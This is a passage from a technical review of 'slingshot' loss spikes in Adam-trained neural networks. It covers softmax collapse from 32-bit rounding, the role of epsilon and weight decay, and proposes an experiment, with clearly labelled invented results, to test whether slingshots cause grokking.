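Adam's two running averages decay at different rates. With the default settings, the average gradient loses 10% of its old value at every step, but the average squared gradient loses only 0.1%.

The researcher who counted slingshots on sparse parity analyzed how this affects a network trained with hinge loss. For a correct label y of 1 or −1 and a network output ŷ, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yŷ). The loss and its gradient are exactly zero once the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin yŷ of at least 1.

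From then on, the average gradient quickly vanishes and only AdamW's weight decay moves the weights. At the learning rate of 0.01 and the default decay of 0.01, they shrink by 0.01% per step. Eventually an output drops below the margin and a gradient g appears. If both averages have decayed to almost nothing, they become 0.1g and 0.001g², and the size of the next step is

$$\alpha\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} = \sqrt{10}\,\alpha \approx 3.2\,\alpha.$$

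Adam's step would be α under a constant gradient. If the following gradients are similar to g, the steps keep growing and reach about 6.6α by the twelfth. These steps also push the weights outwards, because shrinkage brought the gradient back. This explains why the norm rose during the spikes in these experiments.

The average squared gradient takes time to decay. If the returning gradient g is as large as the one before the flat stretch, the old average takes about 6,900 steps to fall to 0.001g². In one run, the gradient returned twice without causing a slingshot, possibly because the average was still too large.

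Early in training, Adam's bias correction prevents these oversized steps. It scales up both averages, so the first step has size α. The correction has worn off by the time slingshots occur, but resetting the optimiser restores it. When the researcher reset AdamW shortly before each slingshot in a run with cross-entropy loss, the spikes became much smaller but did not disappear. The reset is an abrupt change, which may explain the remaining spikes.

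The factor of √10 depends on the default settings. With β₂ = 0.99, the first step would be only α, but slingshots still occurred, and they seemed smaller and more frequent. Several similar gradients in a row can still increase the step to about 2.1α, so the first step alone does not determine whether a slingshot occurs.

### When the average ignores a growing gradient

Adam can become unstable even if the gradient never reaches zero. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* demonstrates this on the loss ½θ², which has a constant curvature of 1. As θ approaches zero, the gradient and its average square v both shrink, so Adam's effective learning rate α/√v rises. If v changes slowly and ε is negligible, then for curvature a the update is approximately

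$$\theta_{t+1} = \left[1 + \beta_1 - (1-\beta_1)\frac{\alpha a}{\sqrt{v}}\right]\theta_t - \beta_1\theta_{t-1}.$$

At the limit of stability, θ flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Substituting θₜ₊₁ = −θₜ and θₜ₋₁ = −θₜ gives

$$\frac{\alpha a}{\sqrt{v}} = 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. In the experiments, the loss spiked when the effective learning rate reached about 38, whatever the original learning rate. Momentum therefore makes Adam more tolerant of curvature. If v has vanished and only ε remains in the denominator, the limit is 38ε/α, or 0.00038 with the defaults, 19 times the bound without momentum.

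Crossing this limit would cause only small oscillations if v responded at once. But v changes by (1 − β₂)(g² − v) per step, so it keeps falling as long as the gradient is smaller than √v, even if the gradient is already growing. With β₂ = 0.99, instability began at epoch 782, and the steps became increasingly unstable until v recovered at epoch 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated.

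Lowering the learning rate over time does not reliably prevent spikes. The paper proves that, on the quadratic loss and without momentum, a learning rate that decays as a power of time, with an exponent between 0 and −1, cannot keep every step stable if β₂ is close enough to 1. Reducing β₂ works better and made spikes rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters.

The paper also proposes a warning measure. Let Ĥ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss after Adam's rescaling, including the correction for momentum. The measure is the curvature along the gradient, and it signals a spike when

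$$\frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

In a small network that learned the function sin x + sin 4x, the largest rescaled curvature exceeded the limit ten times, but only seven spikes occurred, all when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, small batches made the measure noisy, so the researchers required it to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps. This rule matched all seven spikes in that run.

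The measure is more a detector than a forecast. It comes from a formula for whether the next step will raise the loss, and the three-step version needs a measurement from the following step.

This mechanism works reliably on a quadratic loss because the curvature stays fixed while the gradient shrinks. With cross-entropy, both shrink roughly in proportion to the probability on wrong answers, so the ratio of curvature to gradient doesn't necessarily keep rising. The hinge-loss mechanism doesn't apply directly either, because the exact cross-entropy gradient is never zero. In runs without weight decay, something else has to make the gradient vanish and return.

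### Softmax collapse

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so the next one above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Adding a number much smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 therefore leaves the 1 unchanged.

This matters for the softmax because programs subtract the largest logit from every logit before computing the exponentials. If the correct class has the largest logit, it contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the other classes contribute very little. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "softmax collapse" for the case where these small contributions are lost to rounding. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are exactly zero.

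Liu and colleagues put the threshold at a lead of 23 ln 2, or about 16, over the next-highest logit. Barron and colleagues put it at 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, and measure the lead against all the other classes combined. The thresholds differ slightly because results are rounded to the nearest number, so a contribution between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³ rounds up to 2⁻²³ instead of disappearing.

The gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero because the program never subtracts 1 from them. Barron and colleagues give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The gradient is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong class and should be −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct one. Standard software returns zero for the correct class, so the three gradients don't sum to zero as they should.

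Networks in grokking experiments tend to reach this threshold because they can keep reducing the loss by scaling up their logits. Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorisation, the gradients of the output layer lined up closely with the existing weights (cosine similarity up to 0.9). Most of each update therefore made the weights larger without changing any answer.

They also tracked collapse in networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition mod 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when collapse set in. Collapse came later with 64-bit arithmetic. As a check, they took a network that was still generalising and cut off its correct-class gradients at epoch 6,000. It stopped improving in much the same way.

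In an appendix, Prieto and colleagues suggest that collapse might also cause slingshots. Collapse would shrink Adam's average squared gradient until a large step moves the network away from full collapse. They left the question open, although *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had already shown that slingshots can disappear with 64-bit arithmetic.

### Numerical feature inflation

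Liu and colleagues propose a more specific explanation of how collapse leads to a slingshot. Each class has its own row of weights in the last layer, and the loss gradient for a row is the gradient with respect to that class's logit times the features. In exact arithmetic, the logit gradients sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average row, $\bar w$. After collapse, the correct-class gradient is zero and the sum is positive, which makes $\bar w$ drift.

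Let r be the total probability on the wrong classes, C the number of classes and $\bar h$ the average feature vector. Under simplifying assumptions, the two averages change as follows:

$$\bar w_{t+1} = \bar w_t - \frac{\alpha r}{C}\,\bar h_t, \qquad \bar h_{t+1} = \bar h_t - \alpha r\,\bar w_t.$$

The average weight and the average feature each move in the direction opposite to the other. Combining the two equations shows that $\bar h - \sqrt{C}\,\bar w$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha r/\sqrt{C}$ at every step, while $\bar h + \sqrt{C}\,\bar w$ shrinks, so the two averages eventually grow exponentially in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation.

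The growth is too slow to matter at an ordinary learning rate. With ten classes, α = 0.001 and r = 5 × 10⁻⁸, plain gradient descent would take about 44 billion steps to double the averages. If Adam multiplies the gradients by its maximum of 100,000 instead of by α, doubling takes about 440 steps. Inflation therefore depends on both rounding and Adam's amplification.

The derivation assumes balanced classes, a nearly constant r, and features that have almost merged into one point per class. It also treats the features as if training could move them directly. Measurements from Liu and colleagues' networks still fit its main predictions. The average feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then rapidly, and the cosine similarity between the two averages approached −1.

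ResNet18, the only network Liu and colleagues tested that had no spikes, also fits this explanation. Its r kept falling quickly, whereas in the fully connected network, VGG11 and the vision transformer, r fell slowly or stalled before a spike. If r falls in proportion to 1/t, the averages grow only as a power of time. Liu and colleagues did not slow the fall of r in ResNet18 to see whether spikes would appear, so the evidence for this explanation is still only a correlation across architectures.

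As inflation continues, examples with more probability on wrong answers move faster along the common direction, so the features of each class spread out. Some examples eventually lose so much of their lead that they drop back below the collapse threshold. Their correct-class gradient then jumps from zero to about 2⁻²³, or 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, but Adam's averages have adapted to much smaller gradients.

### How large the first step is

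Liu and colleagues estimated that step for a single weight with α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The average gradient before the spike was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. After the jump, Adam's averages become

$$m = 0.9 \times (3\times10^{-9}) + 0.1 \times (1.19\times10^{-7}) \approx 1.46\times10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95 \times (3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05 \times (1.19\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-8}.$$

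The step is therefore

$$0.001 \times \frac{1.46\times10^{-8}}{2.7\times10^{-8} + 10^{-8}} \approx 4\times10^{-4}.$$

The paper's formula has ε inside the square root, which would give an update of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Its stated answer of 4 × 10⁻⁴ requires ε outside the root, as in the usual definition of Adam. That answer agrees well with the measured last-layer updates at the spike, which clustered around ±4 × 10⁻⁴.

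The estimate accounts for the step size at the end of the jump but not for the fortyfold increase, because it does not explain why the steps before the spike were so small. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would already produce steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the measured average was about 10⁻⁵. The earlier gradients may have largely cancelled from one step to the next, or most weights may have had much smaller gradients than the average suggests.

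A larger ε helps because it shrinks the step that a jump in the gradient produces. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the same jump produces a step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 270 times smaller.

### Testing the rounding explanation

Liu and colleagues tested their account by changing one part of training at a time:

| Change | Effect on slingshots |
|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic throughout | None occur |
| 64-bit arithmetic for the loss only | None occur |
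| Logit gradients forced to sum to zero | None occur |
| Batch normalisation just before the last layer | None occur |
| Batch normalisation only inside the convolutional layers | Still occur |
| ε = 10⁻⁶ | Less frequent |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | None occur |
| Layer normalisation just before the last layer | Begin sooner |
| Bias terms in the last layer | Begin sooner |
| All logits kept within 100 of the highest | Still occur |

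The result for the loss alone is the most informative, because the weights and the rest of the network stay in 32-bit precision. The whole series of spikes disappeared. A change in a single spike would mean little, since even the number of processor threads can change a run.

In 32-bit arithmetic, limiting the spread of the logits to 100 prevents underflow, in which numbers become too small for the computer to store at all. Underflow requires a gap of about 103 between two logits.

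Batch normalisation subtracts the average feature over the batch, which removes one half of the proposed feedback loop. This works only immediately before the last layer, because any layers in between can recreate a component shared across examples. That restriction explains how Thilak and colleagues could still see slingshots in a network with batch normalisation in its convolutional layers. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately and leaves the shared component in place.

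Forcing the gradients to sum to zero does not test the feedback loop alone. The method subtracts the average logit gradient from every class's gradient, which stops the average weight from drifting but also restores part of the correct class's gradient. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the result is exactly the true gradient divided by the number of classes. The spikes might therefore disappear because the correct-class gradient no longer switches on and off, even if the feedback loop does not cause them.

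In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero, and set the learning rate to 100,000 to imitate Adam's amplification. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered. Plain gradient descent keeps no averages, so the spike does not require out-of-date averages. Adam's adjustment after the spike allows the network to recover and the cycle to repeat.

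### Why epsilon matters

In an independent test, Barron and colleagues rewrote the cross-entropy calculation so that it never adds a tiny number to 1, which keeps the correct-class gradient accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. The slingshots disappeared in their experiments both with and without weight decay.

In their explanation, Adam's average squared gradient decays once every example in a batch has collapsed. Weight decay or the remaining wrong-class gradients then bring a few examples back below the threshold, and those examples' gradients suddenly return. This explanation combines rounding with the delayed response that also explains the hinge-loss slingshots, and it does not require the feedback loop.

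They also worked out where training should settle when the rounding error is absent. With AdamW, the weights stop moving when the gradient step balances the weight decay:

$$\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon} = \lambda|\theta|.$$

When the gradient is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. The gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where m is the lead of the correct logit over the others combined. Ignoring the smaller effect of λ|θ|, the lead should settle near

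$$m^\star \approx \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

For ε = 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just above the collapse threshold of 16.6. For ε = 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, just below, which explains why training with strong weight decay settled without spikes at that value. The average final leads on addition mod 31, with a weight decay of 1, fit the prediction closely:

| ε | Predicted lead | Corrected loss, 32-bit | Standard loss, 32-bit | Standard loss, 64-bit |
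|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 | 30.1 |

The last row is particularly convincing evidence for the rounding explanation, which predicts that the failure threshold changes with numerical precision. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is 36.7, and the standard loss failed there too once ε was small enough for training to reach it. In bf16, a format with eight binary digits of precision, the threshold is about 5.5, and training stalled near that value.

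Without weight decay there is no such balance, and the lead keeps growing. Once the gradients are well below ε, each step is proportional to $e^{-m}/\epsilon$, so the time needed to reach a given lead is roughly proportional to ε. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would make this phase about a thousand times longer. A run at ε = 10⁻⁵ may therefore show no slingshots because it ended too early.

### Where the experiments disagree

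The sparse parity researcher found no slingshots with plain Adam or with weight decay switched off. But Thilak et al., Liu et al. and Barron et al. observed slingshots without weight decay.

With hinge loss, once the loss is exactly zero, only weight decay can move the weights, so without it they stay fixed. Plain Adam passes its weight penalty through the same averages as the gradient, and the weights settle where the penalty and the gradient balance. Softmax collapse leaves the wrong-class gradients in place, so the weights keep moving even without weight decay.

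This does not explain why the researcher's cross-entropy runs also needed weight decay. Those networks had only one hidden layer, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* also found that slingshots were rarer in shallow models. Liu and colleagues point out that their assumption of freely moving features may fail in such networks. Alternatively, the runs without weight decay may have been too short to reach collapse.

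Slingshots also occur with hinge loss, which involves no softmax, so they do not require softmax collapse. The zero gradient of hinge loss is correct, and more precise arithmetic would not change it.

Label smoothing is another exception, because it replaced the rounding spikes with a different kind of late spike. With targets below 1, the optimal logits are finite and need not reach the collapse threshold. With ten classes and a target of 0.9 for the correct answer, the curvatures of the loss with respect to the logits sum to 0.19 at the optimum, whereas with ordinary labels they approach zero. The gradients and Adam's denominator still shrink while this curvature remains, which is also what makes Adam unstable on a quadratic loss.

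Thilak and colleagues also reported slingshots on their artificial eight-class data with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero. With these settings, each Adam step depends only on the current gradient. A sudden increase in the gradient can still enlarge the step, because ε suppresses very small gradients more than larger ones. If the gradient rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the step grows about fourfold with ε = 10⁻⁸ and about 36-fold with ε = 10⁻⁶. The paper gives one of these ε values for this experiment in its text and the other in its captions.

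### Rounding in language models

More precise arithmetic does not always slow the growth of logits. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model on web text. About 4,000 of the roughly 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable phrases such as "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was computed in 32-bit precision and 498 when it was computed in 64-bit precision.

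The paper attributes the difference to the uneven frequency of tokens. Common tokens pull the average last-layer weight and the average feature in the same direction, which makes the logits grow even in exact arithmetic. Softmax collapse pushes the two averages apart, which partly counteracts this growth. Subtracting the average last-layer weight stabilised the logits, which supports the explanation. But the comparison between 183 and 498 is not about slingshots, and the paper does not say how many seeds it used.

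### One name for several instabilities

The name "slingshot" probably covers more than one instability. In each case, Adam takes steps that are too large for the gradient or curvature it meets, but the reason differs:

| Setting | What triggers the spike | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with ordinary labels | Examples drop back below the rounding threshold | An exact or 64-bit loss |
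| Hinge loss with AdamW | Weight decay shrinks the outputs below the margin | No weight decay, or an optimiser reset in time |
| Label smoothing or a quadratic loss | Curvature persists while Adam's denominator shrinks | A lower β₂ or a larger ε |

Rounding is the best-supported trigger for modular arithmetic with cross-entropy loss and 32-bit precision, the setting of most slingshot experiments. Three groups removed the spikes by making the calculation more precise, and Barron and colleagues shifted the point of failure by changing the precision. The evidence that numerical feature inflation links the collapse to the spike is weaker, because a sudden return of the correct-class gradient would explain many of the same results.

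The cross-entropy runs on sparse parity could belong in either of the first two rows. They used weight decay, like the hinge-loss runs, but with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ their logits could also have passed the rounding threshold. Repeating them with a 64-bit loss would show which row they belong in, because rounding could not be the cause if the spikes remained.

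## Testing whether slingshots cause late generalisation

Without weight decay, slingshots and grokking often occur together, but that does not show that one causes the other. Both could result from the large steps that Adam keeps taking late in training. Four different claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Slingshots accompany grokking | Runs with and without slingshots, followed for equally long | Grokking is equally common in both groups |
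| Slingshots are necessary for grokking | Runs in which something prevents slingshots | Some networks grok anyway |
| Slingshots are sufficient for grokking | Runs with slingshots, followed for long enough afterwards | Some of these networks do not grok |
| Slingshots raise the probability of grokking | The same seeds with slingshots allowed and prevented | Preventing slingshots does not lower the grok-rate |

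The last claim is about what would happen to the same networks if something prevented their slingshots. Comparing runs that happened to have slingshots with runs that did not cannot test this, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Each claim also depends on the training conditions. For example, a network that groks with weight decay and no slingshots does not refute Thilak and colleagues' claim, which is only about training without weight decay.

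### Improvements that follow a spike

In Liu and colleagues' experiment on division mod 97, held-out accuracy jumped at each loss spike and eventually reached 100%. They suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current solution, so training resumes in a different region and may find a flatter solution that generalises better.

The timing fits this idea, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In slingshot runs the network's features barely change between spikes, so almost any improvement would have to come at a spike. The accuracy curve does not show how the same network would have developed if its features could have changed gradually. The paper also lists only one seed for its modular experiments. It reports the rise to 100% at 500,000 steps, but its table of settings lists a total of 100,000, so this run may have used different settings.

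There is more data on sparse parity. The researcher who detected slingshots automatically in 100 runs compared the test loss before and after each one. For comparison, the researcher also measured intervals of the same length without a slingshot, and intervals that began with a jump in a random direction, as long as the slingshot's own movement:

| Interval | Median log ratio of test loss (after/before) | Change in test loss, if the logarithms are natural |
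|---|---|---|
| With a slingshot | −0.438 | −35% |
| Without a slingshot | −0.039 | −4% |
| With a random jump | −0.369 | −31% |

Intervals with a slingshot differed significantly from those without one, but the difference between slingshots and random jumps was not statistically significant. Random jumps produced 83% of the extra reduction that slingshots produced over ordinary training. This suggests that a large disturbance helps in almost any direction, although the test does not show that random jumps and slingshots are equally good.

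The significance test (Mood's median test) counts how many values in each group lie above the overall median. It assumes that the intervals are independent, but several of them can come from the same run and share a network and a training set. If 100 runs had three slingshots each, and results within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 slingshots would provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. A safer analysis would calculate one number per run, such as its median with slingshots minus its median without, and then test whether these numbers centre on zero.

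The comparison intervals were the same length as the slingshots, but the researcher does not mention matching them by training step or by test loss at the start of the interval. Once a network has generalised, its test loss can't fall much further. If many of the comparison intervals came from that stage, slingshots would appear to reduce test loss even if they had no effect.

A lower test loss also does not always mean better answers. If a network gives a wrong answer a logit 20 above the correct one, the loss on that example is about 20. Halving all the logits would cut the loss to about 10, but the answer would still be wrong. Held-out accuracy would therefore be a useful second measure.

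When the researcher reset AdamW shortly before each slingshot, the final test loss and the final local learning coefficient, an estimate of how complex the network's solution is, were both considerably higher than in the original run from the same seed. This is closer to a causal test because it intervenes on the slingshots themselves. But it compares only one pair of runs, and in Ootani's experiments rounding alone changed the outcome for about one seed in six. All the sparse parity runs with slingshots also used weight decay, so they do not test the claim about training without weight decay.

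### Generalisation without slingshots

Thilak and colleagues' appendix contains evidence that networks can generalise without slingshots. When they increased the weight decay on division, addition and multiplication, the slingshot cycles and the long delay before generalisation disappeared, and held-out accuracy became high early in training. They describe these runs as stable in the main text, but report in the appendix that weight decay did not reduce the instability. The runs may therefore have had loss spikes but no cycle of norm growth.

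Their other method scales the last layer's weights and its input features to length 1, then divides the logits by a constant τ, the temperature. This keeps the logits between −1/τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.25, networks reached high held-out accuracy on division and multiplication without instability, and on division the improvement still came late.

On subtraction, the network generalised almost perfectly but became unstable very late in training. Softmax collapse cannot explain this, because with τ = 0.25 the correct logit can exceed the others by at most 8, about half the gap that collapse requires.

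Both methods limit the size of the weights or the logits, so they say little about training with no such limit. Prieto and colleagues obtained grokking without one by changing the softmax. Their version, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$\mathrm{StableMax}(z_i) = \frac{s(z_i)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

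This makes softmax collapse much less likely. With two classes and logits of 1,000 and −1,000, the two terms are 1,001 and about 0.001. The smaller is about a millionth of the larger, which is still large enough to change a 32-bit sum. With the ordinary softmax, rounding removes the smaller term from the sum once the logits differ by about 17.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the table for addition mod 113. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax and no weight decay, but the network grokked with StableMax. It also grokked on multiplication and sparse parity with StableMax. The weight norm increased substantially during these runs, so grokking did not depend on the weights shrinking.

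This is good evidence that networks can grok without slingshots caused by softmax collapse. The StableMax runs may still have had other kinds of slingshot, because the paper does not report how many loss spikes occurred in them. StableMax also changes the loss the network minimises, so these runs do not show what the same network would do with ordinary cross-entropy and no slingshots.

Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights. For plain gradient descent, the update becomes

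$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left(g_t - \frac{\theta_t^\top g_t}{\theta_t^\top \theta_t}\,\theta_t\right).$$

Without the part of the gradient that mainly enlarges the logits after memorisation, a transformer learning subtraction mod 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay. The update used none of Adam's running averages, and Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which also has no running averages. This shows that a network can generalise without slingshots, but not that grokking in the strict sense can happen without them, because this network didn't overfit before it generalised.

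The evidence that grokking does not require slingshots is clearer for models trained with weight decay, because many of the one-layer transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* grokked without them. A typical run of the same kind without weight decay did not grok, so these models do not show whether slingshots can replace weight decay.

### Slingshots without grokking

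Some of Thilak and colleagues' arithmetic runs had slingshots but did not grok. These runs might have grokked later, so they show only that slingshots do not guarantee grokking within the training budget.

Even in the main division run, slingshot cycles began long before held-out accuracy started to rise, so a single slingshot was not enough to make the network grok. If slingshots caused grokking, they did so only after many cycles or after something else had changed.

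### Why the epsilon sweep cannot settle the matter

In the epsilon sweep by Thilak and colleagues, smaller ε led to more slingshots and earlier grokking. But a larger ε also makes each weight update between slingshots smaller. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, 500,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵ would move a weight about as far as 1,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁸. The network with ε = 10⁻⁵ may therefore have failed to grok because its weights had almost stopped moving, not because it had no slingshots.

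Prieto and colleagues found that, in some of their runs, a large ε stopped grokking before softmax collapse had set in. Slingshots and grokking could therefore both become rarer as ε increases, even if neither influences the other.

Repeating the sweep with a 64-bit loss, which prevents slingshots caused by rounding, would help separate the two effects. If smaller ε still led to earlier grokking, slingshots could not be the reason.

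The smaller spikes and slower generalisation in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* are just as hard to interpret, because limiting the gradient or lowering the learning rate can also make the updates between spikes smaller.

### Held-out accuracy when the spikes disappear

More precise arithmetic removes the spikes without changing ε or the learning rate, so it is a better test, but few papers report how this affects held-out accuracy.

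Liu and colleagues do not report held-out accuracy for the runs in which a 64-bit loss removed the spikes. They credit *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), a paper on speeding up grokking, with finding that 64-bit precision reduces slingshots. But that paper only cites earlier advice to use 64-bit precision, and itself uses 32-bit to save computation.

Prieto and colleagues do report held-out accuracy at different precisions. With 60% or 70% of the addition table in the training set, networks generalised better when the softmax used 64-bit rather than 32-bit precision. With 40%, networks didn't generalise at either precision. But they describe the 32-bit networks as getting stuck in softmax collapse, not as going through slingshots. Their results therefore show that collapse harms generalisation, but don't show how slingshots affect it.

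Barron and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. They trained transformers on addition mod 31 with a weight decay of 1, using three to five seeds per setting, and compared several ways of calculating the loss:

| Loss calculation | Slingshots | Correct-class gradient after the collapse threshold | Accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 32-bit | Yes | Zero | 94.3% | 96.4% |
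| Standard, 64-bit | No | Accurate | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrected, 32-bit | No | Accurate | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Zero-sum projection, 32-bit | No | Too small | 97.9% | 48.9% |

In this setting, the networks clearly did not need slingshots to grok. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the corrected loss also led to faster grokking on all five seeds, though an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06, the lowest possible with five seeds.

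The last row helps explain why slingshots might be useful in some runs. Zero-sum projection, which forces the class gradients to sum to zero, removes the spikes but only partly restores the correct-class gradient. At ε = 10⁻¹², it gave far lower accuracy than the standard 32-bit loss, which had spikes.

Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots could lead to generalisation by preventing full softmax collapse. The projection result fits this idea, because networks did worst when they had neither slingshots nor an accurate gradient. However, the projection also changes the gradients for the wrong classes, so it does not test the idea cleanly.

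Barron and colleagues found that, without weight decay, spikes could sharply reduce accuracy. On a² + b² mod 97, the standard and corrected losses gave similar results until a spike under the standard loss cut accuracy to 23%. That spike did not occur under the corrected loss, and accuracy went on to reach 85%. On a³ + b mod 97, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the architecture. In a network with layer normalisation before its output layer and no weight decay, enlarging the earlier weights does not change the logits, but it makes later steps smaller relative to the weights. A slingshot that enlarges these weights therefore acts like an accidental reduction in the learning rate, which may help. Without layer normalisation or weight decay, they expect slingshots to be destructive.

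Liu and colleagues' division experiment does not seem to fit this explanation. They switched off layer normalisation in their main modular experiments and used no weight decay, yet held-out accuracy rose at each spike. The two groups used different tasks and values of ε, and Barron and colleagues' networks were simpler, so the disagreement could have several causes.

No published experiment appears to compare 32-bit and 64-bit losses on the same large set of seeds, without weight decay, and report both slingshots and grokking times.

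### An experiment that could settle it

The division experiment from Liu and colleagues would be a good starting point. It uses a two-layer transformer trained without weight decay, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and β₂ = 0.999. A small pilot could find a coverage at which roughly half to three quarters of the 32-bit runs grok within 500,000 steps. If nearly all of them grokked, the experiment could hardly detect a benefit from preventing slingshots.

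The experimenter would train 100 seeds in each of five ways, with the same initial weights, data split and batch order each time:

- **32-bit loss.** These are the ordinary runs, in which slingshots can occur.
- **64-bit loss.** The program converts only the logits to 64-bit precision before calculating the loss. It should otherwise use the same code, because Prieto and colleagues found that simply rewriting PyTorch's log-softmax function could let networks learn for longer.
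- **64-bit loss with random jumps.** Wherever a seed had a slingshot in its 32-bit run, the program moves the weights in a random direction. Each layer moves as far as it did in the slingshot.
- **32-bit loss with optimiser resets.** When a slingshot begins, the program returns to a copy saved shortly before it, clears Adam's averages and continues. The network can still suffer softmax collapse, but should have fewer or weaker slingshots.
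- **64-bit loss with optimiser resets.** The program clears the averages at the same steps as in the seed's 32-bit run with resets. This shows whether the resets themselves affect grokking.

The random jumps are necessary because computing the loss in 64-bit precision removes both the slingshots and the collapse. If the grok-rate then changed, the experimenter would not know which removal caused the change.

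The experimenter should record every slingshot and the step at which each network groks. The rule for identifying slingshots should ignore held-out accuracy. Training should continue after grokking to check whether later slingshots destroy what the network has learned.

Liu and colleagues report that each modular arithmetic run takes about an hour on one GPU. If that hour covers the 100,000 steps in their settings, the whole experiment would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours.

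### How to read the results

Suppose that the experiment produced these invented results:

| Training | Seeds with at least one slingshot | Median slingshots per run | Seeds that grokked | Median grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit loss | 96 | 7 | 70 | 280,000 |
| 64-bit loss | 0 | 0 | 45 | Not reached |
| 64-bit loss, random jumps | 0 | 0 | 66 | 310,000 |
| 32-bit loss, resets | 15 | 0 | 30 | Not reached |
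| 64-bit loss, resets | 0 | 0 | 44 | Not reached |

These results would refute the claim that slingshots are necessary, because 45 networks grokked without any. They would also refute the claim that slingshots are sufficient within this budget, because at least 26 of the 96 networks that had slingshots with the 32-bit loss did not grok.

To test whether slingshots raise the probability of grokking, the experimenter needs each seed's result with both the 32-bit and the 64-bit loss. Suppose 38 seeds grokked with both losses, 32 only with the 32-bit loss, 7 only with the 64-bit loss and 23 with neither. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.00007. The estimated probability of grokking is 25 percentage points higher with the 32-bit loss, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 36.

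This comparison should include all 100 seeds, even the four that had no slingshots with the 32-bit loss. Removing those four would select seeds by something that happened during training, so the two groups might no longer be comparable.

The random jumps would raise the grok-rate from 45% to 66%, which suggests that a large disturbance helps even when the gradient is accurate. The resets would make almost no difference with the 64-bit loss, so the low 30% rate with the 32-bit loss would probably come from losing the slingshots but not the collapse.

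Other explanations predict different patterns. The numbers below are also invented, and show how many of 100 seeds might grok:

| Explanation | 32-bit | 64-bit | 64-bit with jumps | 32-bit with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any large disturbance helps | 70 | 45 | 66 | 30 |
| Only the slingshot's own direction helps | 70 | 45 | 46 | 30 |
| Slingshots help only by undoing collapse | 70 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
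| Slingshots are a harmless by-product | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Slingshots are harmful | 70 | 90 | 75 | 88 |
| Slingshots are necessary | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If slingshots help only by undoing collapse, the effect of preventing them depends on the method used. Computing the loss more precisely would raise the grok-rate from 70% to 90%, while resetting the optimiser would lower it to 30%. An experimenter who compared only the 32-bit and 64-bit runs could not distinguish this case from one in which slingshots are harmful.

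The claim that slingshots are necessary for grokking is easy to refute but hard to confirm. If none of the 100 networks with a 64-bit loss grokked, the true probability of grokking could still be as high as 3.6%, and some of the networks might have grokked with longer training.

A hundred seeds would be enough to detect large effects. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, and the two outcomes for each seed had a correlation of 0.2, about 72 seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 70% and 60%, the number rises to about 280.

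### Why runs with slingshots are not a fair comparison group

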